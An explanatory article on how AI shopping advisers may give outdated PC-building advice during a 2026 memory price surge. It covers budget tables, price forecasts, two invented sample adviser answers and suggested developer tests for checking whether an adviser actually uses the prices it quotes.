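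Memory prices fluctuated as they rose. In March 2026, TrendForce (2026) relayed reports that 32 GB kits in China had slipped from about 3,800 to 3,200 yuan. PC Gamer was unconvinced that US prices were falling, because one Kingston kit had mostly swung between about $515 and $657 since February. BottleneckPC later cited a Kingston kit that rose from $487.57 in July to $656.99 as its clearest evidence of a trend. If it is the same kit, part of that 35% rise may be another swing. An AI adviser can't tell a trend from a swing using only two prices, and one whose training data on memory came mostly from that March's news might wrongly predict that prices would keep falling.

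### What a model from mid-2025 might recommend

No published test seems to record a chatbot's answer to this buyer, so the following one is invented. It uses only what was known in the middle of 2025:

> I'd get 32 GB of DDR5-6000, which costs about $100. If you keep a lot of programs open, 64 GB is only about $110 more and will last you for years. Building the PC yourself would save money. There's no rush, since memory prices look likely to soften early next year and the sales are coming up.

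All of this was reasonable at the time, including the advice to wait. In its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) of 23 July 2025, TrendForce pointed to high inventories and weak demand, and considered a fall in contract prices for DRAM, the kind of chip used in computer memory, more likely in the first half of 2026. The market turned within weeks.

The training data of a current model with a cutoff in spring 2026 should cover the shortage, but it also includes many more years of guides from when memory was cheap. The risk of outdated advice is greater with cheaper models whose training data ends before the shortage began, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

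### Redoing the budget

A kit takes 8% of a $1,200 budget at about $100 and 41% at $488. The table shows what is left for the processor, motherboard, graphics card, drive, power supply and case. The 2025 prices are the August averages and the 2026 prices are the lowest that BottleneckPC found on 19 November, so the true change is larger than the table shows.

| Memory | Price in 2025 | Left from $1,200 | Price in November 2026 | Left from $1,200 |
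|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB of DDR5 | $222 | $978 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 32 GB of DDR5 | $108 | $1,092 | $488 | $712 |
| 16 GB of DDR5 | – | – | $248 | $952 |

The advice on **capacity** changes first. Buying 64 GB instead of 32 GB used to cost $114 more and now costs $512 more, which leaves too little for the rest of the computer. The choice between 16 GB and 32 GB is closer. There used to be little reason to buy 16 GB, because Tom's Hardware's lowest recorded prices for the two sizes are only about $20 apart, though for modules of different speeds. The gap is now $240, a fifth of the budget. The graphics card usually affects game performance most, so a buyer whose games run properly in 16 GB will probably get more from spending the $240 on a better card. The adviser needs to look up how much memory the buyer's games need, because the models' knowledge of that is old too.

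Reusing old parts saves more money than it used to. A buyer who already owns DDR5 modules can move them to the new computer and save hundreds of dollars. A buyer with a DDR4 computer might keep it and replace only the graphics card, if the processor is fast enough. Adding memory to a DDR4 computer is also cheaper. BottleneckPC found 32 GB of DDR4 for $229.99, less than half the price of DDR5. MemRadar's DDR4 prices had more than doubled in a year but fell by 8% in the six months to September, so an adviser can't assume that DDR4 and DDR5 prices move together.

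On 29 September, Meikleham (2026), in *The reason why prebuilt PCs might be a better buy in 2026*, suggested that buying a ready-made PC might now be cheaper than building a capable one, which used to be the obvious way to save money. One plausible reason is that large manufacturers bought their memory earlier or on better terms. That advantage may not last. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that TrendForce expects laptops in stock during the fourth quarter to contain more expensive components, and desktops may follow. The buyer can compare the two options by subtracting the price of the memory from the price of the ready-made PC. If 32 GB of DDR5 costs $488, a $1,200 PC that includes it is the better deal if its other parts would cost more than $712 separately.

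Some of the old advice doesn't depend on price and is still sound. DDR4 modules don't fit in DDR5 slots, so the buyer needs the type that fits the motherboard. Boards for AMD's current desktop socket, AM5, take only DDR5. Two matching modules are generally faster than one module of the same total size. The model still needs to look up any processor launched since its cutoff, because the processor may use a new socket.

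### Whether to wait

The old answer fails to distinguish between waiting for a discount on one kit and waiting for memory prices in general to fall.

On 24 November, *These are the four cheapest 32GB DDR5 memory kits we've found* (Roach, 2026) reported savings of up to $110. *Best Buy smashes $80 off 32GB of Lexar's Thor DDR5 RAM* (Williams, 2026) reported an $80 discount on a Lexar kit on 2 December, two days after this buyer's question. But a discount matters only if it brings the price below that of the cheapest comparable kit. A $600 kit with $80 off still costs $32 more than the Viper Venom. When Amazon's Black Friday sale opened, the Viper Venom was only $2 cheaper than it had been nine days earlier.

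The outlook for the whole market gives little reason to wait. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts that prices will rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these increases would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. If shop prices rose at the same rate, the $488 kit would then cost between $528 and $639.

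In its newer outlook, from 27 November, TrendForce forecasts the first broad fall in DRAM contract prices for early 2028. According to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026), a sharper slowdown in server purchases could bring that fall forward to the last quarter of 2027. The chips in solid-state drives may get cheaper from early 2027, so a buyer could reasonably start with a small drive and add another later. Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) lists reasons for the uncertainty, including US policy changes that could slow data centre construction.

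These forecasts deserve some distrust. TrendForce first expected contract prices to rise by 8–13% in the last quarter of 2025, then raised this to 18–23% in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). By 27 November 2025 the forecast was 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). The July bulletin had described a fall as more likely in the following quarter, but TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) forecast a rise of 90–95%. These errors were all underestimates, but future forecasts could be too high. The adviser should therefore date forecasts as well as prices, and search for the latest revision before using a forecast.

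### A dated answer

With these facts, the adviser could answer:

> This advice is for the US as of 30 November 2026. I'd look at ready-made PCs before buying parts. A $1,200 one with 32 GB of DDR5 is the better deal if its other parts would cost you more than $712 separately. If you already have a PC, could you tell me its processor and memory type before you order anything? You may need only a new graphics card. If you build, I'd start with 16 GB of DDR5-6000. On 19 November, Amazon listed a Patriot Viper Venom kit at $247.99 for 16 GB and $487.99 for 32 GB, and I'd put the $240 difference towards the graphics card. Another kit of the same speed and size at a similar price, sold by Amazon or the maker, would do as well. I'd choose 32 GB only if one of your games needs it, or if the price gap shrinks to less than a better graphics card would cost you. I wouldn't wait for memory prices to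 fall in general. On 27 November, TrendForce forecast that wholesale prices would not start to fall until early 2028, or late 2027 if demand weakens, though its forecasts for this market have been far off before. I haven't confirmed today's price and stock for these kits, the prices of the other parts or of any particular ready-made PC, or sales tax and delivery.

The answer gives the specification first and uses the Patriot kit as an example, because the cheapest product can change within days. On 10 November, BottleneckPC's cheapest 32 GB DDR5-6000 kit was a Corsair at $484.99, but nine days later that kit cost $613.99. A buyer following advice to get the Corsair would then have paid $129 more, while advice to buy any kit with that specification for about $490 would still have worked.

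The prices in the answer are marked as unconfirmed because they are eleven days old. An adviser with a live price feed should replace them just before answering. The forecast has a separate date because it will go out of date at a different time. The buyer can check the conditions for choosing 32 GB without asking again.

### A new price with the old reasoning

Now suppose the adviser searches for the price of memory and nothing else. It might produce this answer, which is also invented:

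> A 32 GB DDR5-6000 kit costs $487.99 on Amazon in the US (19 November 2026). Memory is one of the cheapest ways to make a PC last longer, so 64 GB is worth getting if you can. Building the PC yourself saves money. If you're not in a hurry, I'd wait a few months, since memory prices usually come down.

The price is correct and has a date, a seller and a country. Software that checks quotations against the fetched page would approve it. But a buyer who follows the advice either spends $1,000 on memory and has $200 left for everything else, or waits for a price drop that forecasters don't expect for a year or more.

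The conclusions in this answer probably appeared many times in old buying guides in the model's training data, so it can repeat them without deriving them from the price. In Shepard's experiments, a correction was less likely to fix an answer that also depended on a second fact, and advice about a $1,200 computer depends on far more than two facts.

The other prices in the budget may also be out of date. MemRadar's prices for common NVMe solid-state drives rose by 131% in the year to September, so a drive the model prices at $80 might now cost about $185. Graphics cards also contain memory, and Williams (2026) warned on 1 July in *AMD's Radeon GPU prices could be increasing this July* that AMD might raise its prices because of the shortage. An adviser that updates only the memory price will overestimate what the remaining $712 can buy.

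One way to prevent this is to have the model write down the reason for each piece of advice before it answers, with the number that the reason depends on. The system can then look up those numbers and have the model decide again:

| Old advice | Reason to check | In late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 64 GB | It costs about $114 more than 32 GB | It costs $512 more, so drop the advice |
| Choose 32 GB over 16 GB | The difference is small | The difference is $240, so check what the games need |
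| Build it yourself | Parts cost less than a finished PC | Uncertain, so compare actual prices |
| Wait | Forecasters expect prices to fall | They expect no general fall before late 2027 |
| Match the memory to the motherboard | The other type doesn't fit | Unchanged |

A simpler check compares the fetched price with the price the model remembers. Here the fetched price is 4.5 times the remembered one. The developer could require the model to discard its remembered advice about that kind of product and start again from the budget if the ratio exceeds a limit, perhaps 1.5. Nobody seems to have tested either method on shopping questions.

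A developer can test whether the AI adviser uses the prices it quotes. The developer gives it the same buyer's request twice, first with a listing that shows the 32 GB kit at $108 and then with one that shows it at $488, and changes the other memory prices to match. If the adviser recommends the same computer both times, it is quoting the price without using it.
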